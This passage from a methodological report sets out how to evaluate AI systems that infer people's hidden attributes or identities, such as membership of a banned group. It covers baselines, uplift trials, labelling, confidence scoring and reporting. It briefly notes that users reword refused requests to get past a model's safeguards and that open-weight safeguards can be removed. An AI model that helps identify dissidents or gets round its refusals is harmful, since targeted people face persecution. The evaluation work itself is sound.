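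Their criticism of labels applies more strongly when officials are looking for something vague, such as "extremism" or "unreliability". They describe how annotators who disagree about a person's race often settle the matter by majority vote, and how developers then treat the result as the truth when they test the model. A police force could likewise train a model on its officers' past suspicions. The model might get a high accuracy score by predicting those suspicions well, but the score would not show that the people it flagged had done anything.

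## Measuring what the AI system adds to existing methods

System A's enrichment factor of 28 compares its list with names drawn at random, a baseline that almost any method beats. Suppose 600 of the banned organisation's 1,000 members are men under 30 from one province, and 30,000 people in the population of a million fit that description. One in 50 of these men is a member, compared with one in 1,000 people overall, so a security service could reach an enrichment factor of 20 by using a population register to pick names from this group. If evaluators compared every method only with chance, they would have to classify the register as a dangerous capability, along with postcodes and most published official statistics.

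An evaluator can solve this problem by comparing the AI system with the best method the attacker already has. In 1,000 investigations, the attacker finds 20 members with the register and 28 with System A. System A finds 1.4 times as many members, or 8 more for every 1,000 people investigated. An evaluator needs to give both figures. If only one person in 100,000 were a member and the enrichment factors stayed the same, the ratio would still be 1.4, but the attacker would have to investigate 12,500 people with System A to find one more member than with the register.

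Even 1.4 may be the wrong ratio, because an attacker who gets an AI system can keep using the register. Suppose System A separates members from non-members as well among these 30,000 men as it does elsewhere. An attacker who scores only this group and investigates the top 1,000 would find about 144 members, 7.2 times as many as with the register alone. But if System A's scores reflected only that members tend to be young men from that province, combining it with the register would add little. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by testing the attacker's existing methods with and without the AI system.

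### What a general pattern explains

Privacy researchers also need a baseline when they judge whether a dataset reveals something about a person. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis and Wagner (2025) imagine an attack on a dataset of professions that infers people's sex with 98% accuracy. The people are construction workers, and the attack always predicts "male". Its accuracy is 48 percentage points higher than that of a coin toss, but no higher than that of a guess based on the person's profession.

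To set a baseline, Francis and Wagner remove a person's record from the original data, train a predictor on the rest, and use it to predict the person's hidden attribute. Its correct predictions must come from general patterns rather than the person's own record. The privacy loss is how much better an attack on the released, anonymised data does than this baseline. Earlier methods also left the person out, but they anonymised the remaining data and reran the same attack on it, which usually gives a weaker baseline. They also measured accuracy over everyone, so they could miss an attack that works well on only a few people.

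Francis and Wagner let the attack and the baseline abstain, then combine precision P with what they call recall, R. In their paper, R is the share of people for whom a method gives any answer, right or wrong. With their suggested settings,

combined score = P × [1 − (log R / log 0.0001)³],

and if R is 0.0001 or less, the score is simply R. The privacy loss is the attack's lead over the baseline as a share of the largest lead possible:

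loss = (attack score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score).

They treat a loss above 0.5 as a possible risk and one above 0.75 as serious.

The test used nine datasets, anonymised by randomly swapping values between records. With 80% of the values swapped, the old and new methods both rated all 8,883 attacks safe. With only 20% swapped, the new method rated 25.5% of the attacks at risk or serious that the old one had rated safe. The reverse happened for about 1.5%. Much of the difference came from letting attacks abstain. Without that, even the stronger baseline would have rated 17.1% of the attacks safe when the full method did not. There was no independent record of which attacks were really dangerous, so the 25.5% measures disagreement between the two methods, though there are good reasons to prefer the new one.

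An evaluator can't use this score unchanged to evaluate a search of a population. System B names 100 people out of a million and is right about all of them, but it scores only 0.0001 because its R is 0.0001. System A lists 1,000 names, 97% of them wrong, and scores 0.016. Francis and Wagner argue that nobody would bother with an attack that works on one person in 1,000. That is plausible for an attacker who pays for each attempt, but much less so for one who can assess a million people cheaply and doesn't mind whom they find.

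Their baseline also serves a different purpose, which is to isolate how much the release of a dataset harms the people in it. It in effect assumes an attacker who has all of the original data except one person's record, and they say explicitly that it does not model what a real attacker knows. In a threat evaluation, this baseline would assume the attacker has data they may not have, and then subtract everything they could have done with it.

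Results for the two purposes can differ widely, as a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied models that recommend a dose based on a patient's genes and background. They found that an attacker with such a model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. The attack was 22 points more precise than guessing from how common each marker is. Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the attack on patients whose records were not used to train the model. Francis and Wagner point out that the gain was only 3 points when measured against the results for those patients, and conclude that the original study was wrong about the privacy risk.

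They are right about the patients in the training data, since taking part added little to their risk. But an attacker who had no other way to learn how doses relate to genes would still gain the full 22 points, and could use the model on people who were never in the data. An attacker who already knew the relationship from medical journals would gain less. Evaluators have to find out which kind of attacker they are dealing with, because neither the 22-point nor the 3-point figure shows this.

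### The dispute over the US census

A long argument about the US census also stemmed from a missing baseline. In 2019, as Francis and Wagner recount, John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported that the Bureau had reconstructed individual records from the tables it published after the 2010 census. Each record gave a person's block (the smallest census area), sex, age, race and ethnicity. About 46% of the reconstructed records matched a real one. The Bureau claimed to have re-identified 17% of the population by linking the reconstructed records to commercial data. This experiment became the Bureau's main justification for adding random noise to the 2020 census statistics.

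Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never calculated how many matches guessing would produce. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people and found that a random combination of age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's match rate of 46.48%.

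*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) uses real census data to compare the Census Bureau's attack with simply guessing the most common race and ethnicity on a person's block. The Bureau's attack inferred race and ethnicity with 75% precision for 85% of people, but the attacker had to know each person's address, age and sex. Guessing from the block gave the same precision for 98% of people and required only an address.

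*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023), a reply from the Bureau's side, argued that Ruggles and Van Riper had scored their guesses too generously. The Bureau matched each real person at most once, while the simulation counted a success whenever anyone on the block fitted the guess. Under the simulation's rule, guessing "50-year-old female" every time would score 57%, although such women made up less than 1% of the population. The criticism is fair and applies to any evaluation that scores the baseline more leniently than the AI system.

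Earlier results suggested that the average obscured differences by block size. On blocks with fewer than ten people, Ruggles and Van Riper found that random guesses got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, whereas the Bureau's reconstruction matched on all four characteristics just over 20% of the time.

The Census Bureau's revised analysis, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), added two baselines. One guesses the most common race and ethnicity on the person's block, and the other guesses at random in proportion to the block's mix. The simulated attacker has either commercial data from around 2010 or accurate data, meaning the address, sex and age that people gave the census.

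| People and attacker's data | Precision of reconstruction | Most common on block | In proportion to block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, accurate data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed people, commercial data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed people, accurate data | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

Over the whole population, the reconstruction does slightly worse than the better guess with commercial data and barely better with accurate data. The critics were right that the 2019 figures proved very little. The most exposed people are those whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one on their block, who share their sex and age group with nobody else there, and whose block has only one reconstruction that fits the tables. For them, the reconstruction is right about 95% of the time. With commercial data, this group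 contains 908,000 people, or 0.3% of the population. The attack gave an answer for 587,000 of them and was correct for 560,000.

Guessing the majority would find almost no members of a minority, because they differ from their neighbours. An evaluator who compared only the averages would therefore conclude that the reconstruction added nothing to a search for them, even though it might add a great deal.

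The 95% figure for commercial data still overstates how well a real attacker would do. Abowd and colleagues used confidential census records to decide who belonged to the group, and included only people whom the commercial data placed on the correct block. Only about 106 million of the 287 million commercial records had the correct block. An attacker couldn't tell which addresses were wrong, and so would make more mistakes. Accurate data would remove this problem, but few attackers would have it for the whole country.

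The guesses may also be too weak a baseline, because neither uses names and an attacker who had names would surely try to use them. Francis and Wagner note that the attacker in this scenario does have people's names, and that surnames often reveal whether someone is Asian or Hispanic.

### Which alternative to use

Several baselines are reasonable for an AI system that infers things about people, and each leads to a different conclusion.

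| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | The list's value to someone with no other information | Makes ordinary statistics look dangerous |
| Demographics | The gain over a population register | Too weak if the attacker has better data |
| Conventional classifier | The gain over older machine learning | Requires known targets for training, which many attackers lack |
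| Human analyst | The gain over skilled people | Depends heavily on how much time the analyst gets |
| Older or open-weight model | The effect of releasing the new model | Leaves out the danger from models already available |

The choice of baseline can matter more than any difference between AI systems. Lermen and colleagues, for example, compared their language models with an older statistical method that identified almost nobody at high precision. An investigator with a search engine would presumably have done much better, so the comparison is little evidence of what the models would add for an attacker who could hire an investigator.

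Attackers also differ in the data and tools they already have. A security service with phone records and a list of a group's known members can train a classifier, while an abusive former partner may have only a search engine. The same model could add little for the security service and a lot for the former partner, so an evaluator has to name the attacker before choosing the baseline. The evaluator should also put as much effort into the baseline as into the AI system, because spending a month on the model's instructions and an afternoon on the classifier will overstate the gain.

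An open-weight model is a sensible baseline for release decisions, because attackers can download it whatever the developer decides. But repeating the comparison with every new model can hide accumulated gains. If each of ten successive models finds 1.2 times as many targets as the one before, no single release looks important, but the last model finds about six times as many as the original baseline. A second comparison, against a fixed baseline, would reveal the total gain. Google DeepMind's thresholds for other kinds of misuse already use a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI.

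### Trials with and without the model

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model and see what they achieve. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model. They define the uplift ratio as

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

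For the security service with its register, U is 7.2, as calculated earlier. The combination also finds about five times as many members as System A alone.

If an evaluator randomly assigns people to work with or without the model, differences in skill should average out, and the remaining gap in results shows what the model contributed. A trial also captures how people respond to the model's output, which a test of rankings leaves out. They may ignore a correct answer, spend hours on a confident wrong one, or notice an error that the model would have repeated.

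Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing uplift studies often had too few participants or no proper control condition. They recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold increase. If an attacker finds 20 targets per 1,000 names without the model, detecting a fivefold increase would take roughly 220 names in each condition, and detecting a 1.4-fold increase would take about 9,500. Both figures assume that every name is an independent trial. Names chosen by the same participant tend to be right or wrong together, so the real requirement is higher.

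If people without the model find nothing, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability, which deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense for a task that novices clearly can't do, but when targets are rare, people may find none through bad luck. Someone who checks 100 names from the register's group would find two members on average, but has a 13% chance of finding none.

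A trial also needs to record how long analysts take, because a model that saves time can help an attacker even if it doesn't improve the list of targets. In Anthropic's tests, a model assessed in minutes what an analyst would need hours to read. Suppose each investigation takes an analyst five hours, and the model can do four hours of that work without losing accuracy. The same staff can then investigate 5,000 people instead of 1,000.

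| Method of choosing names | Members found in 1,000 investigations | In 5,000 investigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 1 | 5 |
| Register | 20 | 100 |
| System A alone | 28 | 82 |
| System A within the register's group | 144 | 345 |

Saving labour raises the number of members found from 20 to 100, even when the names come from the register and the AI does no ranking. A trial that gave every participant the same number of names to check, and counted only the members found, would show no uplift. System A alone finds fewer members than the register at 5,000 investigations, and the two find the same number at about 3,000. An evaluator who measured the gain from ranking at one budget could therefore be wrong about whether ranking helps or hurts at another.

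### Better ranking or more investigations

An attacker can spend money on a better ranking or on investigating more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study the same choice for governments that want to find the people most in need of help. They measure success by the share of those people whom officials screen, which is recall, and define

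prediction-access ratio = gain from screening more people / gain from better prediction.

If the ratio is 2, additional screening is more cost-effective than the improvement in prediction as long as it costs less than twice as much.

Whether better prediction or screening more people helps more depends on R², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the predictions explain. Better prediction helps most when R² is close to 0, or when it is close to 1 and officials can screen exactly as many people as there are in need. In between, screening more people usually helps more. For example, a small increase in the share of people screened helps more than an equally small increase in R² if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the group in need is between 3% and 50% of the population, and officials can screen no more people than that group contains.

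Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model's R² was only 0.15. Screening the 10% with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of those who would be out of work for over a year, and screening the top 25% found 56%. Replacing the model with a decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper lowered the share found by only 1–8%.

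These results don't transfer directly to a search for rare targets. One person in 1,000 is far below the 3% minimum. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also treat false positives as harmless. That is reasonable when a wrongly flagged jobseeker only gets an interview, but it leaves out what Herley's attacker loses on each wasted attempt. They find that extra capacity is overwhelmingly valuable when officials can screen very few people, but this is partly because the added capacity is large relative to the starting capacity. For an attacker who can investigate 1,000 people in a million, one more percentage point of the population means 10,000 more investigations, or 11 times as many in total.

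Their method of comparing the decision tree with the better model is more useful here. They calculate how many more people officials would have to screen with the tree to find as many people in need as the better model finds. Raising System A's AUC from 0.80 to 0.85 increases the number of targets in its first 1,000 names from 28 to 51. Without that improvement, the attacker would have to investigate about 2,400 people to find 51 targets, about 1,400 more than with it.

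The same calculation can measure what System A adds to the register. With the register alone, the attacker would need 7,200 investigations to find the 144 members they can find in 1,000 by using both. System A therefore saves 6,200 investigations. At five hours each, that is 31,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one analyst.

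## Designing and reporting the evaluation

There appears to be no standard way to evaluate an AI system that searches for people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers. Much of its checklist applies here, but it doesn't cover how to design a test. The procedure proposed here combines that checklist with scoring methods from drug discovery, medicine and privacy research. Nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

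### Fix the scenario before seeing results

The evaluator first writes down which attacker the test is about and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. For the banned organisation in the running example, the plan might look like this:

| Decision | Choice in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker | A security service that can read most people's posts |
| Population | One million residents |
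| Attribute | Membership of the banned organisation |
| Prevalence | 1 in 1,000, with results also at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 |
| Follow-up budgets | 100 and 10,000 people |
| Cost of a check | Five hours of an analyst's time |
| Baseline | Picking names with the population register |
| Result that would cause concern | At 100 checks, five times as many members as the register finds; at 10,000 checks, 100 more members |

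An evaluator who picks the budget after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion. For example, a developer who wanted System B to look harmless could report only its results for 100,000 investigations, where it finds fewer than half as many members as System A.

An evaluator can also make a useless system look useful by accident. In a test with 1,000 known targets, a system that ranks people at random has about a 10% chance of putting at least one target in the top 0.01%. If that happens, an evaluator who tried many budgets and reported only the 0.01% budget would give the system an enrichment factor of 10 or more.

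The treatment of ties can decide a result. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether 33 models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A draft of the analysis split each model's answers at its median confidence, where many answers were tied. 31 models passed when ties were counted as high confidence, but 28 failed when they were counted as low. Cacioli dropped that method, listed the other rules settled after seeing the data, and calls the results descriptive until someone tests the rules on new data. Evaluators who have to change their plans should do the same.

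Prompts need tuning before a test, and this should be done on different people from those in the final measurement. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* used a separate development set for this in its Reddit test with a one-year gap.

### Find people whose answers are known

The evaluator also needs people whose true attribute or identity is on record. Each source of such people has its own bias:

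| Source | Realism | Main bias | Risk to the people studied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic people | Low | A model may leave neater clues than people do | None |
| Consenting volunteers | High | People with something to hide may not volunteer | Moderate, if data leaks |
| Self-disclosed links | High | These people were not trying to stay anonymous | Moderate, and they may not know about the study |
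| One history split in two | Medium | The two halves are unusually alike | Low to moderate |

Data about synthetic people is the easiest to share. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) describes simulated comment threads in which language models played invented people. The researchers then labelled the attributes a reader could infer from each comment. But a test that scores only attributes the comments reveal can't measure how often a system wrongly flags people who reveal nothing.

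In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) created 48 accounts for synthetic people on X, but X suspended 21 of them. They also tested models on 1,384 real people who had reported their usernames, age, gender, social class and politics in a 2018 survey. One researcher queried the models, which needed the real usernames, and gave the other researchers scrambled ones.

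Alizadeh and colleagues argue that their study created no new information, because the survey had already recorded the true answers. That is reasonable for those four attributes, but a model reading someone's profile could also infer an illness or a religion. The volunteers also joined the survey years before chatbots could look them up. An evaluator who wants to reuse old data should ask for consent again where possible.

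Testing on self-disclosed links and split histories probably makes recall look too high. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* argues that the false positive rate should still hold for other people, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about them. This seems too optimistic for a search like the one in the example, because a rate measured among technology enthusiasts is weak evidence of the rate among journalists and academics who write about the banned organisation.

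The evaluator could sensibly develop the test on synthetic people and use volunteers for the main results. Few members of a banned organisation would volunteer, so the evaluator would need a harmless substitute, such as membership of a small hobby club whose members agree not to mention it online. Real members may be harder to identify than hobbyists, because clubs differ from underground movements and a hobbyist who mentions the club online risks nothing. The evaluator should report results for careful and careless volunteers separately.

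### When the label is uncertain

Some attributes have no agreed answer. Political leaning is the best-studied example, and measured accuracy depends heavily on whose leaning researchers choose to label. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, found that methods with a reported accuracy above 90% were barely 65% accurate on people who discussed politics only occasionally. They could confidently label only 262 of 10,000 such people. Accuracy may therefore be below 65% for the rest, whose posts contained too little evidence for human readers to label them confidently.

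Newer models are better at reading text, but they don't fix unrepresentative samples. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (2023) cites a method whose accuracy ranged from 62.5% for some types of user to 97.2% for people who followed politicians. Another method reached 78% accuracy on about 42,000 people whose party registration was on record.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of label. Debate.org users had stated their own party. The researchers labelled Reddit users Republican if they were popular in a conservative forum and Democratic if they were popular in a Democratic one. The majority vote of five human readers matched 92% of the Reddit labels they checked, but the readers agreed with one another only moderately. People popular in a partisan forum are also probably easier to classify than people who rarely discuss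 politics.

A labelling error rate of a few per cent does little damage when half the people in a test are Republicans, but it ruins a test for a rare attribute. Suppose a labelling method recognises 99% of the 1,000 members of the banned organisation but also mislabels 1% of everyone else. It would label 990 members correctly and 9,990 other people wrongly. If a system reproduced this answer key perfectly, about 91% of the people it identified as members would not belong to the organisation.

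For rare attributes, the evaluator should start with people for whom there is strong evidence of the attribute, such as a membership record or their own statement, instead of labelling a random sample. When an attribute is vague, like "extremism", the evaluator can score the system under both a strict and a loose definition. If the results differ widely, the report should give both.

### Get a ranking from a language model

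The measures proposed here need a score for each person, but language models usually give an answer without one. The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model how likely the person is to be a target, from 0 to 100. However, models use few of those numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that one model gave only eight different confidence values across a whole dataset, and that it gave exactly 95% more than half the time.

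Suppose 5,000 people share the top score and 50 of them are targets. An attacker who can check 1,000 people has to pick among the 5,000 at random and will find 10 targets on average. The evaluator should report that average, because breaking ties by file order, for example, could give any number from 0 to 50.

Merdjanovska and colleagues show that the handling of tied confidence scores can change how methods rank. They scored five methods by how accuracy rises as a model withholds its least confident answers. One method ranked first when they drew straight lines between the few available thresholds, but last when they drew steps. They recommend steps, because a user who relies on a threshold can't stop partway through a group of ties. An attacker with a fixed budget can stop partway by choosing at random among the tied targets, so the average over those random choices is the better measure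 here.

As a remedy, they propose averaging over the probabilities a model assigns to every digit it might write, which turns "95" into a finer score such as 93.7. On the dataset with eight values, this produced 630. The evaluator needs access to the probabilities, which open-weight models provide but many commercial services do not.

A second way is to ask the same question several times and count how often the model gives the same answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares this agreement with stated confidence on three mid-sized models. In humanities subjects, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.685 for one statement of confidence and 0.713 for agreement among eight answers. An equal mix of both signals, from only two answers, reached 0.749. The mix is a good default, although the AUC doesn't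 show whether it works best at the very top of a list.

The third way is to show the model two people at a time and ask which is more likely to be a target. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, sorting proposed matches this way raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4% in the Reddit test with a one-year gap. In the film test, recall was only 0.7%, compared with 3.1% for stated confidence, but the model comparing pairs was weaker than the one stating its confidence. Fifteen rounds of comparisons among a million people would take 7.5 million questions, so this method suits a shortlist better than a whole population.

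None of these scores is dependable enough to use unchecked. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement among repeated answers, stated confidence, and the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, using 50 difficult science questions. Agreement correlated most strongly with being right, but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. With so few questions, all the differences could be due to chance.

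An evaluator can easily adapt Cacioli's check by comparing the share of correct flags that have high confidence with the share of wrong flags that do, using the attacker's likely cut-off for high confidence. If the shares are 30% and 3%, high confidence multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by 10. If the shares are equal, confidence is useless at that cut-off, though it may work at another. In Cacioli's data on 0–100 confidence, most models failed at a cut-off of 50 and passed at 90 to 95.

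The check also needs at least 35 errors from a model to confirm that the model stays confident about practically all its errors. Cacioli tested 20 models on two-choice questions. Fifteen passed and one failed, but only six of the 20 results reliably stayed the same when half the questions were used.

A model's estimate of its own list's quality can't replace measurement. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) asked models to rank search results and predict their scores on measures such as precision in the top ten. The predictions mostly exceeded 80%, far above the actual scores, and larger models did not predict much better. A model that overestimates its performance could still produce a useful ranking.

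### Separate refusals from abstentions

Reporting refusals and abstentions together can hide most of a capability, because a model that abstains lacks the evidence to answer, while one that refuses might have answered a differently worded request. In the interview test in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, the agent searched for 33 scientists and named 11, apparently getting nine right. (The 7% success rate given earlier counts all 125 interviewees, including 92 for whom it never searched.) The paper describes the other 22 cases as "refusals or abstentions". If all 22 were abstentions, recall was 27%. If all 22 were refusals, and the agent would have been right as often on them as on the 11 it named, its underlying recall was 82%.

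Recording a refusal as a wrong answer is even worse. An earlier version of Cacioli's analysis logged 71 refusals by DeepSeek-R1 as confident errors. This logging error alone made the model look most confident when it was wrong.

The evaluator should therefore count correct flags, wrong flags, abstentions and refusals separately, and run the test with safeguards both on and off. The test with safeguards off measures what the model can do for someone who gets past them, while the test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user would get. The test with safeguards on should also allow for users who reword refused requests, as the police academy student did. If each rewording had an independent 20% chance of working, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 67% of the time. For an open-weight model, the result with safeguards off matters most, because users can remove them.

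### Weight the results to match the population

A random sample of 100,000 people would contain only about 100 members of the banned organisation. The evaluator can instead test 1,000 known members and 100,000 non-members, then give each person a weight:

weight = number of such people in the population / number in the test.

When the population has 1,000 members, each member in the test counts as one person and each non-member as 9.99 people. To estimate what an attacker would find by checking 10,000 people, the evaluator goes down the ranking and adds up these weights until they total 10,000. System A's ranking reaches that total after about 127 members and 988 non-members. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, each member would count as 0.1 of a person, but the scores would stay the same, so one test can cover the whole range of prevalences.

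The evaluator can also oversample journalists and academics who write about the organisation, and give them their own weight. But weighting can't correct for volunteers being less careful than dissidents. Weighting also assumes that a person's score doesn't depend on who else is in the test. Pairwise sorting breaks that assumption, which is one reason *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* reports no low-prevalence results for its strongest attack. An evaluator who uses pairwise sorting has to rerun it on groups with a realistic mix of people.

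The number of non-members in the test limits how low a false positive rate it can confirm. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 non-members with no errors. With one error, it takes about 47,000. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would make at least one error among 30,000 non-members about a quarter of the time, so the evaluator should plan to include more than 30,000.

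Testing 30,000 non-members may not be enough for System B. Even if it flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, it would flag 100 non-members in the population along with 100 members, for a precision of 50%. Confirming a precision of 90% would take about 270,000 non-members.

Members among the supposed non-members cause the opposite error. If the evaluator drew 100,000 people at random to serve as non-members, about 100 would be members, and System B would correctly identify 10 of them. Counting those 10 as false positives would halve its estimated precision, from 100% to 50%. To avoid this, the evaluator can either confirm that the people are not members or treat them as a sample of the whole population, as in the Bayes enrichment factor.

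Ruling out a danger depends more on the number of known members. If the system flags none of 300 known members, its recall is probably below 1%, but in the example it could still find up to 10 members.

When comparing two systems, the evaluator should test both on the same members. Ash and Hughes-Oliver describe McNemar's test, which uses only the targets that one system finds and the other misses. If the first system alone finds b targets and the second alone finds c, the test statistic is (b − c) / √(b + c). A value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. For example, if b is 60 and c is 40, the statistic is 2.

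Cost may limit the size of the test. The web-searching agent in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* cost $1 to $4 per person, so running it on 101,000 people would cost roughly $100,000 to $400,000. A cheaper model that only reads supplied posts could cover many more people, but its results would be weaker evidence about an attacker who lets the model search the web.

### Fill in the report

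The next two tables show the expected scores of Systems A and B in a test with 1,000 members and 100,000 non-members. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals that allow for chance in who ends up in the test, but not for unrepresentative volunteers or wrong labels. The first table assumes a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

| Measure | A, 100 checks | B, 100 checks | A, 10,000 checks | B, 10,000 checks |
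| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members found, system alone | 5.5 (2–14) | 100 (73–100) | 127 (107–150) | 109 (91–130) |
| Enrichment factor, system alone | 55 | 1,000 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| Members found, register alone | 2 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Members found, system and register | 31 (17–56) | 100 (73–100) | 461 (439–482) | 279 (265–294) |
| People wrongly flagged, system and register | 69 | 0 | 9,539 | 9,721 |
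| Members found per 1,000 hours, system and register | 61 | 200 | 9.2 | 5.6 |

At the larger budget, the register finds four members per 1,000 hours. Either system alone finds fewer, but System A combined with the register finds more than twice as many as the register alone.

System B made no mistakes in the test, but its range at 100 checks is still wide. Its true recall could be as low as about 8.3%, and it could wrongly flag about 30 people in the population. In that worst case, the attacker would be choosing among 83 members and 30 non-members, with no way to tell them apart.

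The second table gives the precision of each system alone.

| Prevalence | A, 100 checks | B, 100 checks | A, 10,000 checks | B, 10,000 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 40% (16–70%) | 100% (97–100%) | 12% (10–14%) | 11% (9–13%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.5% (2–14%) | 100% (73–100%) | 1.3% (1.1–1.5%) | 1.1% (0.9–1.3%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% (0.2–1.6%) | 10% (8–12%) | 0.13% (0.11–0.15%) | 0.11% (0.09–0.13%) |

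The report should also give recall at several fixed precisions, because some attackers limit their errors instead of their budget. When 1 in 1,000 people is a member, System B finds 10% of members at 90% precision, while System A finds almost none. At 1% precision, System A finds more members than System B, 18% compared with 11%.

The hours in the first table cover only checking. System B reads a million people's posts to find its 100 members, while System A, used with the register, reads the posts of only 30,000. At one cent per person, reading costs $10,000 for System B and $300 for System A. If an attacker restricted System B to the register's 30,000 people, it would find about 61 members in 100 checks, still twice as many as System A.

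The number of people wrongly flagged also needs a comparison. With a fixed number of checks, it falls as a system improves, because more of the people checked are members. Using the register alone, the attacker would investigate 9,800 innocent people in 10,000 checks, slightly more than with either combination. But if the AI system makes 10,000 checks possible where the attacker would otherwise have made 100, the fair comparison may be with the 98 innocent people investigated in those 100 checks.

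### Turn the result into a decision

The plan named two results that would cause concern. The first was finding more than five times as many members as the register at 100 checks. Both systems far exceed that, even at the low ends of their ranges. The second was finding over 100 more members than the register at 10,000 checks. System A finds about 261 more. System B finds about 79 more, with a range of 65 to 94, so the test rules out the second concern for System B in this scenario.

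The evaluator needs one limit based on the ratio and another based on extra members. At the larger budget, the ratio limit would fail on its own because the register already finds 200 of the 1,000 members, so even a perfect system could find only five times as many. A limit based only on extra members would fail at the smaller budget, where no system can find more than 100.

If the whole range lies above a limit, the developer should act, for example by adding monitoring, restricting access or delaying release. If the whole range lies below it, the developer can go ahead as far as this scenario is concerned. If the range includes the limit, the evaluator should run a larger test, and the developer should meanwhile assume the danger is real. Otherwise a developer could avoid restrictions by running a test too small to find anything. This caution matters more for an open-weight model, since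 the developer can't take it back after release.

Choosing the limit is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and no statistical method can settle it. Developers have a commercial reason to set it high. Governments can also have a conflict of interest, because some are the attackers in question and a security service might want the capability for itself. An independent body would be a better choice if it included likely targets, such as journalists and exiled activists, and organisations that help victims of stalking. It should set the limit before the test, and someone else should run the test.

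McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose notable disagreements about what their results mean, and how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. In this kind of evaluation, readers could use both disclosures to see whether the people most at risk had objected and whether there was time to consider their objections.

### Decide what to keep unpublished

The plan, sample sizes, error counts and completed tables can be public. The prompts, search tools and code that got the best results should usually stay private, along with any data on real people. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* withheld its matching code and processed data even though a university ethics board had approved the research.

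Secrecy makes a result harder to trust because outsiders can't repeat the test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing that party's statement about them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends reporting risks, decisions and uncertainties to regulators or internal review boards and to auditors. A third party close to an intelligence service would be a poor choice for this kind of test.

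A list of the clues that most often give people away would show dissidents what to delete, but it would also show attackers where to look. Broad categories of clues, such as mentions of a workplace or a local venue, are probably worth publishing because many attackers already know them. It is harder to decide whether to publish an unexpected clue that only a model had detected, and the evaluator might warn the people affected first.

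The test itself can also be dangerous. Anthropic restricted its models' searches in its location test, and wanted to be cautious about whether and how to test them without those restrictions. A test on 100,000 real people would produce 100,000 profiles, including guesses about people who don't have the attribute. The evaluator should store only the scores and labels needed for the results, and delete everything else as soon as someone has checked the calculations.
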